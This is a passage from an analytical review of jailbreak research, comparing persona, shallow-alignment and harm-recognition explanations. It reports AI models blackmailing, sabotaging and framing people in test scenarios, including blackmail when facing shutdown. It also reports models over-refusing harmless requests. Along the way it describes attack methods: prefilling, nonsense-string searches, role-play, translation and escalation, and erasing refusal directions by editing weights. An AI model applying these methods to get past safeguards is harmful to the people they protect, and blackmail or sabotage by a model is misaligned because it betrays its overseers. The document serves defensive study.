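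They describe three ways to do this. Someone with access to the model's internal states can add a fixed vector that moves every answer from good towards bad. The second way, which doesn't require that access, is to write a prompt that calls up a bad persona. The third is to edit the model's answers with a second model, trained on data that the aligned model supplies. For instance, ChatGPT refused to rewrite a sentence so that it justified Russia's attack on Ukraine, but it readily rewrote a justification into a neutral sentence. An adversary can collect many such pairs and train the second model to make the reverse edit.

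The mixture model shows how the paradox could arise. Safety training lowers α, which lengthens the prompt an attacker needs, but it may also raise β, which shortens it. Suppose the bad component of a base model has a weight (α) of one in a thousand, and each sentence gives 0.4 nats of evidence for it (β). An attacker then needs about 17 sentences to reach even odds. If training lowers the weight to one in a million but raises the evidence to 2 nats per sentence, seven sentences are enough. Wolf and colleagues found β to be about five times smaller in a base model than in the chat model, but they treat the paradox as an open conjecture and note that base models take little effort to provoke.

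The wider evidence gives the paradox limited support. Many newer assistants have become harder to jailbreak, which we wouldn't expect if better alignment generally made jailbreaks easier. A clear internal distinction between good and bad also helps the defender, who can keep the model on the good side, as capping keeps a model near the Assistant. With a closed model, only the developer can make that kind of change. The experiments on the Assistant Axis don't test the paradox directly, because the axis doesn't separate good from bad. An angel and a demon are equally far from the Assistant along it.

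### The safety of the whole system

Andréoletti replied to the commenter that even if alignment belongs to characters, what matters is whether the model as a whole is safe. Alignment by default would then require first that it is easy to train a good character, and second that it is easy to make that character so dominant that realistic attacks don't displace it. Andréoletti considers jailbreaks strong evidence against the second claim and weak evidence against the first. The commenter agreed that the second claim is mostly false.

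This reply is convincing about safety, since a cyberattack does the same damage whether the Assistant or DAN wrote the code. But the persona view still affects what we can infer about a model's goals from a jailbreak. A model with a good but easily displaced Assistant does harm mainly when something displaces it, whereas a model whose Assistant has bad aims can do harm without that. The therapy-like conversations show that an Assistant can be displaced without an attack.

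Safety training also affects what the model writes outside the Assistant's role. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a document about making a biological weapon, with no user or assistant in it, and the model always changed the subject. They also had it complete a user's message that reported a coin flip, where heads meant a task Claude likes and tails one it strongly dislikes. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of this test, the base model mostly gave the two about equal chances. Some of the Assistant's preferences evidently spread to text attributed to other people.

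Some defences are designed to extend that spread. *Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) trains a model against attacks the model itself generates, aiming for safety that holds whatever persona it adopts. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) trains a safety-minded role into the model's parameters. It cites earlier studies in which hostile personas made models much more toxic, while merely prompting them with friendly personas gave limited protection.

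### Jailbreaks that change no character

Many jailbreaks, including encoded requests, nonsense strings and false justifications, name no character. When a user with a sad story persuades the Assistant to help, the Assistant is still the one speaking. The commenter accepted this and attributed such cases to gullibility. Andréoletti counted them as weak evidence that the Assistant itself is not robustly aligned.

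Marks and colleagues suspect that a nonsense string exploits a bug in the model, which keeps portraying the Assistant but does it badly, as a drunk author might write a character badly. They don't think the string makes the Assistant seem like someone who would comply. On this account, nonsense strings are close to adversarial images, though role-play is not.

The character, or persona, assigned to a model can still affect how well a nonsense string works, even when the string isn't tailored to that character. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) searched for such strings with and without a persona in place, and the two searches produced exactly the same string for 79.6% of the requests. Yet whether the attack worked depended strongly on the model's persona when it answered.

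Jailbreaking by translation is a borderline case for this view. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, located Qwen's Assistant Axis separately in 31 languages. Its similarity to the English axis, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. The model's default state was further from the English Assistant in languages with less text on the web. In all 30 languages other than English, the default state fell below a capping threshold set for English, so that cap would alter even ordinary answers.

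Yoo and colleagues suggest that a model in a rarer language may need only a small push to leave the Assistant character, which would help explain why translated requests succeed. One of their own results fits this poorly, because when Qwen was told to play a role, it took it on fully in 82% of answers in the most common languages but only 38% in the rarest. Qwen may be worse at playing any character in those languages, including the Assistant.

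It can also be hard to tell persuading a character from changing it. In a conversation from *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), Claude hesitated to act out a mental breakdown because doing so might affect people it spoke to afterwards. The user pointed out that this instance of Claude would end with the conversation, and Claude agreed to go on. The user's argument persuaded Claude, but it also led Claude to take on a new role. The paper suggests that all the jailbreaks it discusses are simply ways of steering a conversation and shaping the part the model plays.

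### What the view predicts

If a role-play jailbreak works by replacing the Assistant with another character, the model's internal state should move away from the Assistant before the harmful answer, and successful attempts should move it further than failed ones. An encoded request or a false justification should move it less, even when the jailbreak succeeds. If every successful jailbreak produced the same shift, the shift might be only a side effect of complying with the request.

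If a jailbreak calls up another character, the model's behavior should, contrary to the control view, also change in ways the attacker didn't ask for. A model told to speak as a swindler to explain one fraud may also lie about the weather or try to cheat the user. Researchers can test this by asking the model unrelated questions while it plays the role.

The two views also imply different defences. If another character is answering during role-play, training on more examples of the Assistant refusing should do little to help. Training that makes the Assistant harder to displace, or that gives other characters the same limits, should work better, but neither should do much to stop a user who lies to the Assistant.

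## The view that safety training leaves only shallow habits

A user who lies to the Assistant usually gives it a reason to help that conflicts with its training to avoid harm. The philosopher Raphaël Millière (2025), in *Normative conflicts and shallow AI alignment*, argues that many of the most effective and persistent jailbreaks exploit such conflicts. In his view, models comply because safety training has taught them habits instead of an ability to reason through a conflict.

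### Conflicts between norms

The norms of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can conflict. An accurate answer about a poison is helpful and honest but may be harmful, and flattery may please a user without being honest. Millière accepts that jailbreaks also work by disguising a request, giving examples of compliance or assigning a role, but he thinks many of these succeed mainly because of the conflict between norms. A prompt can force the model into a bad trade-off, or hide the conflict, for instance inside a story where safety seems not to matter.

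The conflicts Millière describes resemble what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, but Wei and colleagues also count continuing text plausibly as an objective. Millière's conflicts are between norms that the developer wants the model to follow, so a careful person could face them too.

One of Millière's examples is a student who asks for help practising a debate in which one side defends a hateful position. Even if the student is real, helping conflicts with avoiding hate speech. Millière uses the case to answer the objection that jailbroken models merely fail to notice that the stories they are told are absurd. He adds that models can readily recognise an absurd story when asked directly, which suggests that they understand the situation but weigh it badly.

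### How people handle conflicts

The philosopher W. D. Ross distinguished duties that carry some moral weight from what a person ought to do all things considered. Someone who has promised to meet a friend has a duty to go, but a stronger duty to stop and prevent a serious accident on the way.

Millière connects this with dual-process theories in psychology, which divide moral thinking into fast, intuitive responses and slower reflection that can notice a conflict and override them. Reflection often fails under time pressure, mental load or distress, and con artists take advantage of this. For example, a caller may claim to be a colleague locked out of files just before a deadline, which sets the duty to help against the duty to protect information. An employee who pauses can ask what would happen if the caller were lying, or whether there is a safer way to help. Security training can improve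 both the first reaction and the reflection.

According to Millière, ordinary language models have no such second step. When a prompt triggers two conflicting trained responses, which one the model gives depends on the prompt's wording. The company can train the model to resist that wording, but attackers then find another.

The comparison with people is the least tested part of the argument. Millière cites research on how people get fooled, but no experiment in which people and models face the same attacks. People may also resist partly because they remember earlier attempts to trick them, while a model usually has no record of such attempts. Ye and colleagues' forged reasoning worked even when its arguments were absurd, which fits the idea of shallow habits but is hard to describe as a conflict between norms.

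### The first few words of a reply

Two findings from 2024 gave "shallow" more exact meanings. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared chat models with their base models. The smallest Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The team then made the base models start their replies with a refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma. Base models already tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training could make a model score well just by changing how its replies open.

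To check whether it had done so, the researchers fed each chat model a harmful answer $y$ to a request $x$, one token at a time. At each position $k$ they measured how far its predictions differed from the base model's:

$$D_k=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big).$$

The difference between the chat model and the base model was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would. In a prefilling attack, the attacker supplies the opening of the model's reply. Llama 2 produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40.

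Ordinary safety training rarely includes answers that start harmfully and then refuse, because people don't write such samples and a model that refuses at once seldom produces one for graders to judge. So Qi and colleagues constructed 256 such examples and trained Llama 2 on them, along with harmless material. Prefilling then succeeded in only 2.8–4.5% of cases. The success rate of GCG, which searches for nonsense strings, fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same benchmark, so the shallowness of safety training probably explains only part of the model's weakness to GCG.

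These experiments are dated, since they used Llama 2 and the first Gemma models. Later work has explained the pattern and shown how to change it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the pattern mathematically. Once a reply has begun as a refusal, the model already continues it correctly, so training has little to correct in the later words.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed unsafe text much further into the reply than a standard method did. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0 on the study's scale, compared with 3.3 for the standard method, and the models resisted prefilling better. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, also reports changes that last through the whole response to a harmful request. The shallowness therefore comes from particular training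 methods, which developers can improve.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow in this sense. Its own method has the model write an assessment and a decision before the reply. The effect of training then spreads across the assessment and peaks around the decision. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe accordingly, so a few words still strongly influenced the reply, although they now came after an assessment.

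### From one refusal direction to several

The other finding concerns the model's internal states. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

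The result is an activation direction, a line in the space of the model's internal states along which a property varies. The researchers calculated many candidates from different layers and positions and kept the one that best controlled refusal.

The models stopped refusing most of 100 harmful requests when the team erased that direction, and refused harmless requests when the team added it. Gemma, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

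The researchers could also make the erasure permanent by editing the model's parameters. This is a weight-level attack, which removes refusals by changing the model instead of its input. It cost less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. On a benchmark of 159 harmful requests, the edited Qwen models gave harmful answers to 78–84%. The smallest edited Llama 2 model did so for 22.6% with its default safety instructions and 79.9% without them. Scores on general knowledge, science and mathematics hardly changed.

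Arditi and colleagues also examined one nonsense string in a small Qwen model. Adding it to harmful requests suppressed the refusal direction to close to its level for harmless requests, while random strings of the same length did not. This suggests how an input resembling an adversarial example might disable a refusal, though the evidence is limited to one string and one model. The team also cautioned that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

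Later papers also contradict their claim that a single direction governs refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions in every model it tested. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had a similarity of 0.4–0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

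Yet pushing a model along any of these directions had almost the same effect on how often it refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusals. Erasing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30–50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Refusal therefore has a more complicated internal structure than the 2024 study suggested, but a simple intervention can still control much of it.

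### Three meanings of "shallow"

| Meaning | What researchers measure | Failure it would explain |
|---|---|---|
| Few words | How much training changed each part of a reply | A harmful opening leads to a harmful answer |
| Few directions | How many internal directions control refusal | A small edit to the parameters removes refusals |
| No deliberation | Whether weighing reasons changes the outcome | A new conflict between norms leads to a harmful answer |

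None of these implies the others. A judge may deliberate for weeks and announce the verdict in two words, and a model could likewise weigh a request carefully and then express its conclusion through the first few words of its response or a single direction in its activations. An attacker who overwrote those words or erased that direction would stop the model from acting on its conclusion, but wouldn't show that the model hadn't deliberated.

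A model can also lack deliberation without being shallow in the other ways. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on artificial examples, after which it could break off a harmful answer 40 tokens in, although it hadn't been taught to reason about safety. Joad and colleagues studied ordinary chat models that don't reason at length before answering, yet the models' refusals involved many different directions.

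The number of words that safety training affects is also independent of the number of directions the model uses. One model might use a single direction to check every word it writes, and so could refuse at any point. Another might use dozens of directions to choose its opening words and then stop checking. Developers could make the second model resistant to prefilling without making it harder to attack through its parameters.

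### Do reasoning models deliberate?

Millière found that DeepSeek-R1 could still produce harmful content, although reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer and so might seem to have the capacity he finds missing. R1 sometimes mentioned a safety concern in its reasoning and then gave the harmful content in its answer. In another case it refused in its answer but had already set out the dangerous information in its reasoning. Asking R1 to deliberate about a piece of harmful text could also get it to write that text.

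Millière holds that real deliberation requires a model to reliably notice conflicts between norms, judge how much each norm matters in the circumstances, settle the conflict on principle and act on the result. His examples show that R1 could fail at this, but a few conversations with one model can't show how often it does.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open reasoning models using 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand harmless ones. They trained a probe to predict, from a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, whether it would finally refuse. The probe was right about 76–88% of the time, averaged over refusals and compliant answers. A similar predictor given only the first word had almost no predictive power, so the information was in the internal state.

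They also cut the reasoning short at different points and had the model produce eight final answers from each point. If a share $q$ of these were refusals, they scored the disagreement as

$$4q(1-q).$$

The score runs from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split. After a fifth of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2 (a 95-to-5 split would score 0.19), and the rest of the reasoning rarely changed the outcome.

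An early decision can still be a good one. A pharmacist doesn't have to reflect for long before refusing to poison someone, and Ri and colleagues accept that some requests are just as clear. But none of the four models got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones when reasoning was switched on. Their reasoning sometimes swung between arguments for refusing and for complying, but 71–92% of these swings had no detectable effect on the final answer. The rest usually moved the answer in the direction of the argument, so these models seem to deliberate, but only rarely. The largest model had about 20 billion parameters, so the best commercial models may deliberate more.

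A refusal that gives reasons is also weak evidence that the model deliberated. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason for 92% of its refusals, while 92% of the older GPT-4o's refusals came with no explanation. Newer models may be better at explaining their refusals without refusing for the reasons they give.

### Training that teaches reasons

If safety training leaves only shallow habits, teaching models the reasons behind their rules should help. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching a model the text of its safety rules and training it to reason about them before answering. Millière considers this promising but unfinished. On one benchmark, o1, which was trained this way, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, but 28% of the attacks still succeeded. On a public platform where people compete to break models, attackers succeeded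 slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o.

Yong and Bach trained a small reasoning model on a small amount of safety reasoning about harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. The model resisted several attacks it had not been trained on, including prefilling and harmful questions rephrased in the past tense. It was less robust on a collection with nearly 5,000 jailbreak tactics. Some of what it learned evidently carried over to new attacks, but not enough to cover the variety users have invented.

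In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained smaller models on safety reasoning written by stronger reasoning models. When they sampled eight answers to each jailbreak prompt, many prompts that had worked on the first try got safe answers more than half the time. The model's internal state after an unsafe answer was closer to that of the same model before this training than it was after a safe answer. Choosing the answer least like the earlier model's cut attack success by an average of 28–35%, depending on the benchmark. The models had learned to reason about safety but did not rely on that reasoning consistently.

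A model may give fewer harmful answers after safety training because it refuses more requests overall. If it had learned to weigh reasons, it should comply with fewer harmful requests and also refuse fewer harmless ones. Ri and colleagues tested six training methods and found that they mostly reduced one of these errors while increasing the other. One method cut a Qwen model's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 6.0% to 44.6%. Another made OpenAI's open model refuse fewer harmless requests, but raised its compliance with harmful ones from 26.5% to 71.7%.

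Anthropic has applied the idea more broadly. In January 2026 it published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), which describes the values and behaviour it intends Claude to have and plays a central part in training. The document mostly explains its principles but sets some firm rules for especially dangerous cases.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in invented workplace situations where it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the AI's answers in the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%.

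A much smaller dataset worked just as well, even though it was less like the test. In it, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and Claude gave thoughtful answers. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

This is good evidence that training on explanations can generalise further than training on examples of correct behaviour. It is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because the tests measured misconduct that nobody had requested. It also doesn't show that Claude deliberates, because the training data contained reasons given to the user but no private reasoning. The explanations may have taught Claude broader habits, which would still be useful.

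Anthropic has also proposed a training stage in which a model reads documents about its intended principles, and the reasons for them, before it sees examples of good behaviour. The rationale is that examples alone often fit more than one rule. A model that has already read the reasons is more likely to pick the intended rule. This stage addresses both shallow habits and the narrow rules that Andréoletti describes.

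Deliberation is risky because an attacker can try to influence it. Yong and Bach's earlier experiments showed that models can reason their way out of a refusal even without being prompted to. For a nerve agent recipe, a fixed rule may be safer than weighing the user's story each time. Millière's remedy therefore suits requests whose harm depends on the circumstances better than requests that a model should never grant.

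### What lies beneath a refusal

If refusal is a thin layer, it matters what a model does without it. The model may have a harmful tendency that refusal was suppressing, or it may have only general knowledge and a readiness to follow instructions, so the loss of refusal alone does not show that the model is inclined to do harm.

Arditi and colleagues' results fit the milder possibility. Preliminary tests suggested that erasing the refusal direction left a model's personality and its behaviour outside refusal unchanged. Scores did fall on a test of truthfulness, for example by 2.3 percentage points in the largest Llama 3 model. The team suggests this is because the test includes conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which models often refuse to discuss. If refusal had been holding back a general wish to do harm, erasing the direction would probably have changed ordinary conversations more obviously.

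*Teaching Claude Why* offers some evidence for a less reassuring answer. Kutasov and colleagues think a model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect where its safety training has gaps. In a dramatic story about an AI facing shutdown, that may include blackmail, because AIs often behave badly in science fiction. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the test had a different name, which suggests that some of its good behaviour was tied to the Claude character. Readiness to follow instructions can't fully explain the blackmail, but the blackmail appeared in particular kinds of story, which is different from a general wish to do harm.

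### What the view predicts

If refusals depend on only the first few words of a reply, training that also covers later words should make attacks that control the opening much less effective. It should have less effect on attacks that persuade the model before it starts to reply. If refusals depend on only a few directions, small changes to the parameters should still remove them, even from models that resist every known jailbreak prompt.

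If Millière is right about deliberation, training a model against particular jailbreaks will do little against new conflicts between norms. Training it to weigh the norms should help more with new conflicts, and should reduce harmful answers without making the model refuse more harmless requests. After such training, changing the reasons in the model's written reasoning should also change its decision more often than it does now.

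On all three meanings of "shallow", a model could still judge a request harmful after its refusal has failed, because recognising harm and refusing to help can be separate abilities. Whether it would also do harm that nobody requested depends on what remains when refusals are removed. If only knowledge and general helpfulness remain, the model should still respond to ordinary requests as an ordinary assistant would.

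## Does a jailbroken model still recognise harm?

If a jailbreak makes a model mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, the model has made an error like the classifier's when it mislabels the panda. But if the model correctly judges the request harmful and answers anyway, something else has to explain the answer. Andréoletti argues that models break a rule they know, which requires the model to have recognised the harm. The other views depend on this less. A character like DAN might well know that a request is harmful and not mind, and a shallow refusal can fail whether or not the model noticed the harm.

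### Asking the model and reading its activations

The simplest way to measure harm recognition is to show the model a request and ask whether it is harmful. But the question changes the input, so a model that answers correctly may not have made that judgement while it was complying. Asking the model about itself is even less reliable. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) removed the safeguards of a Qwen model in several ways. Most of the resulting models said they were no more likely than a typical assistant to comply with harmful requests, even though they complied with nearly all of them.

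The other way is to read the model's activations. Researchers find a harm direction, $v_{\text{harm}}$, by the same kind of subtraction that gave the refusal direction, and measure how closely the state for a new request, $h$, points along it:

$$\text{harm signal}=\cos(h,\,v_{\text{harm}}).$$

A chat model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so this direction may represent harm, refusal or a mixture.

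Probes that seem to detect harm inside a model may be detecting something more superficial, such as wording. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to tell harmful from harmless requests using the internal states of seven models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on requests from the collections used in training, but recognised only 0–43% of the harmful requests in two new collections. On the training collections, a method that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes.

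The team then replaced the harmful content of each request but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified these requests as harmless only 8–37% of the time. When they also reworded the harmless requests, accuracy rose to 83–100%, so the probes had been relying heavily on phrasing. A probe can therefore indicate harm that the model doesn't represent, or miss harm that it does. Stronger evidence comes from changing the model's internal state and checking whether its judgement changes too.

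### Before the reply

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested 25 types of jailbreak on four chat models. For each effective type, they calculated the average change it made to a model's internal state. Subtracting one type's change usually also stopped the other types from working, even when one was a nonsense string and the other was readable. On prompts that had all succeeded before, subtracting any type's change reduced the average success rate to below 14%, while subtracting a random change of the same size reduced it to 57–71%.

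To test whether the shared mechanism was a failure to notice harm, the researchers measured the harm signal at the end of the instruction. Effective jailbreaks lowered it in most of the models, most of all in the larger Vicuna model and much less in MosaicML's MPT. However, a larger drop didn't reliably mean a more successful jailbreak. Jailbreaks that hid the request among innocent writing tasks lowered the signal most but were not the most effective, while a villain role-play lowered it less on Qwen and worked 97% of the time. The researchers concluded that hiding harm may not be the only way to jailbreak a model, and cautioned that their evidence was correlational.

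*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that the signal Ball and colleagues measured was harm. Models refused far fewer harmful requests when the researchers removed the chat template's markers that follow the user's last word. This suggested that refusal might form at these markers, after the model has read the whole request. The researchers therefore compared the model's internal state at the last word of the request with its state at the last marker.

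The informative cases were the model's mistakes, when it accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last word of the request, the internal state for accepted harmful requests resembled the state for refused harmful requests. At the last marker, a few tokens later, it resembled the state for accepted harmless requests. Wrongly refused harmless requests resembled accepted harmless requests at the last word and refused harmful requests at the last marker. The internal state thus seems to reflect harm at the end of the request and refusal at the last marker.

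Zhao and colleagues then tested the two directions by asking the model whether a request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. The model answered "No" for a harmless request. Its answer changed to "Certainly" when they pushed its state along the harm direction, but stayed "No" when they pushed it along the refusal direction.

The result for the harm direction is convincing, because the push made the model give an agreeable answer instead of a refusal. The result for the refusal direction is weaker. In a comment on the team's LessWrong summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, one of the researchers said that the test counted the answer "No" as a refusal. A direction that only makes the model more likely to write "No" would therefore give the same result, even if the model's judgement did not change. According to the team's conference slides, the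 refusal direction also produced "No" when the request was to make a bomb.

When Zhao and colleagues applied these measurements to jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some of them. A detector based on the harm signal in a Qwen model correctly classified 75% of the successful persuasive jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. The Qwen model had therefore represented most of those requests as harmful before it complied.

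Much of the conflict with the 2024 study comes from the position of the measurement. Ball and colleagues measured at the end-of-instruction tag, where Zhao and colleagues find refusal, so what looked like a loss of harm recognition may have been partly a loss of refusal. Ball and colleagues knew of this problem and repeated the analysis with an average over every token of the instruction. The drop in measured harm recognition became smaller in three of the four models but didn't disappear, so some jailbreaks probably do hide harm from the model.

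### During the reply

Whether a jailbroken model still recognises harm also depends on the kind of jailbreak. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds on a Llama and a Qwen model with about 8 billion parameters each. On Llama, the DAN role-play suppressed refusal but left the harm signal intact. PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request persuasively, pushed the harm signal below its level for harmless prompts. When an attack disguised the request as computer code, the model lost both the harm signal and the refusal signal.

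Two findings complicate the rewriting result. PAIR raised the refusal signal on Llama even in successful attacks, which counts against the idea that this signal decides whether the model refuses. On Qwen, rewritten requests kept moderate to high levels of both the harm and refusal signals in at least one late layer. Zhao and colleagues' persuasive prompts also mostly kept their harm signal, so persuasion doesn't consistently hide harm.

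Chua and colleagues then tracked both signals during the reply, using a new harm direction found by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones. The harm signal was strong for role-play and rewriting, and moderate for disguised code. They conclude that a model recognises harmful content while producing it, even if it missed the harm in the request. By then it has begun to comply, and the prefilling experiments showed that chat models are bad at stopping once they have started.

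The measurement does not fully support this conclusion. A direction that separates harmful answers from harmless ones may respond to dangerous subject matter, without any judgement that the answer is wrong to give. The team also measured the signal for each kind of attack at the point in the reply where it peaked, which makes a signal easier to find.

Gradual escalation seems to weaken a model's recognition of harm. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) took the final harmful answers from five successful jailbreak conversations and fed them back to a small Llama 3 model, varying how much of the preceding conversation they included. Probes classified each token of the answer as harmful or harmless. They classified fewer tokens as harmful when more of the conversation was included. When a direct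 request replaced the conversation, the probes classified the same answer as harmful again.

On this evidence, a slow approach makes a model treat its own harmful answer as ordinary. But the researchers trained the probes on single exchanges and then applied them to long conversations, and Wang and colleagues' probes failed because the type of input changed. The model might still represent the harm in a form that these probes couldn't detect. The evidence also comes from only five conversations.

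| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal before the reply | Harm signal during the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Mostly kept | Strong |
| Persuasion and rewriting | Kept in some studies, lost in others | Strong |
| Disguise as code | Mostly lost | Moderate |
| Gradual escalation | Not measured | Weak, and weaker after more turns |

Role-play is therefore the clearest case of a model recognising harm and complying anyway, while disguised code is the closest to an adversarial image. This fits Wei and colleagues' two causes of jailbreaks, with competing objectives explaining role-play and mismatched generalisation explaining disguised code.

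### Connecting recognition to refusal

If a jailbroken model registers harm but doesn't use it, training that ties refusal to the harm signal should help. Chua and colleagues trained their models to show both signals on every harmful request. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{refusal}}$ be the strengths of the two signals and $m$ a target level. The penalty for a harmful request is

$$\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{refusal}}),$$

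which is zero only if both signals reach the target. For harmless requests, the model pays a penalty if either signal is positive. The same rules apply to the signals in the reply.

Coupling the signals reduced the average success rate across four kinds of attack from 43% to 9% on Llama and from 63% to 13% on Qwen. Ordinary refusal training on the same data reduced it to 16% and 26%, but also made the models refuse 24% and 34% of the harmless requests in a test of overcaution. The models with coupled signals refused about 3%. Better use of the harm signal evidently lets a model refuse more selectively than general refusal training does.

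The defence was least effective against disguised code, where there was little harm signal to connect. The attacks' success rate fell only from 35% to 29% on the small Llama model and from 42% to 34% on Qwen, though it fell much further, from 69% to 24%, on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The tests didn't include attackers who knew about the defence. Training on about 160 harmful examples was enough to undo it.

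In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) directly strengthened the models' internal harm signal on ambiguous but innocent prompts. When this made the models read a prompt as harmful, Qwen and Mistral refused more than 90% of the time, while Llama usually answered and added a warning. Recognising harm therefore leads to refusal much less reliably in some models than in others.

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the fewest changes to a jailbroken model's internal state that would make it refuse again. In Llama, six to eight changes in the early layers were enough on average, and in Gemma 3, about nine in later layers were enough. A successful jailbreak can thus depend on a small part of the internal state. These counts don't show whether the changes restored the model's recognition of harm or only its refusal.

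### Three ways of removing safeguards

Kabir and Tiganj removed the safeguards from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with three weight-level attacks. They fine-tuned one copy of each model to imitate harmful answers, rewarded another for producing its own harmful answers, and edited the refusal direction out of a third. All the resulting models scored close to the maximum of 5 for harmful compliance, but they differed in almost everything else.

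To measure recognition of harm, the researchers asked each model how far a request violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how much usable harmful guidance it asked for. They also tested whether models complied with harmful requests less often after a short reminder to consider safety before answering.

| | Imitated harmful answers | Rewarded for harmful answers | Refusal direction removed |
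|---|---|---|---|
| Judging requests harmful | Severely reduced | Close to the original | Reduced in Qwen, mostly kept in Llama |
| School mathematics, Qwen (originally 84%) | 75% | 84% | 85% |
| School mathematics, Llama (originally 77%) | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Harm score before and after the reminder, Qwen | 4.8 → 4.1 | 5.0 → 1.0 | Moderate fall |
| Harm score before and after the reminder, Llama | 4.9 → 2.5 | 5.0 → 2.7 | Larger fall than in Qwen |

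The most striking results came from the models trained by reward, which carried out almost all harmful requests yet rated the same requests as serious violations that a safe assistant should refuse. This shows that a model can lose the tendency to refuse harmful requests while still recognising that they are harmful.

Kabir and Tiganj also claim that the reminder had a negligible effect on the models trained to imitate harmful answers because those models had lost their awareness of harm. Their figures support this for Qwen but not for Llama. The Llama model trained to imitate harmful answers fell by 2.4 points, and the one trained by reward fell by 2.3. Since the first had largely lost the ability to judge requests and the second had kept it, that ability can't have determined their response to the reminder.

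The reminder may have worked partly as an instruction to refuse, since it told the model to consider whether a safe assistant should. The models trained by reward still followed instructions nearly as well as the originals, while those trained to imitate harmful answers had become much worse at it. That could explain the difference on Qwen even if the models were equally aware of harm. On Llama, imitation also damaged general ability so badly that the model's coding score fell from 68% to zero, so its lower harm score might reflect confused answers as much as caution.

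The researchers then put the original refusal signal back into each model's internal state. This largely repaired the models whose refusal direction had been removed, partly repaired those trained by reward, and did not help those trained to imitate harmful answers. The models trained by reward had kept much of their original refusal signal, but it no longer controlled their behaviour.

Rewarding models for one kind of harm also led them to do other kinds. Models trained on a single category, such as deception or security risks, averaged about 4.6 out of 5 across 16 categories and scored only slightly higher on the category they were trained on. The main exception was the model trained on privacy violations. The models' behaviour on harmless tasks suggests that they had learned something broader and less sinister than a general aim to do harm, although such an aim could also explain these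 scores.

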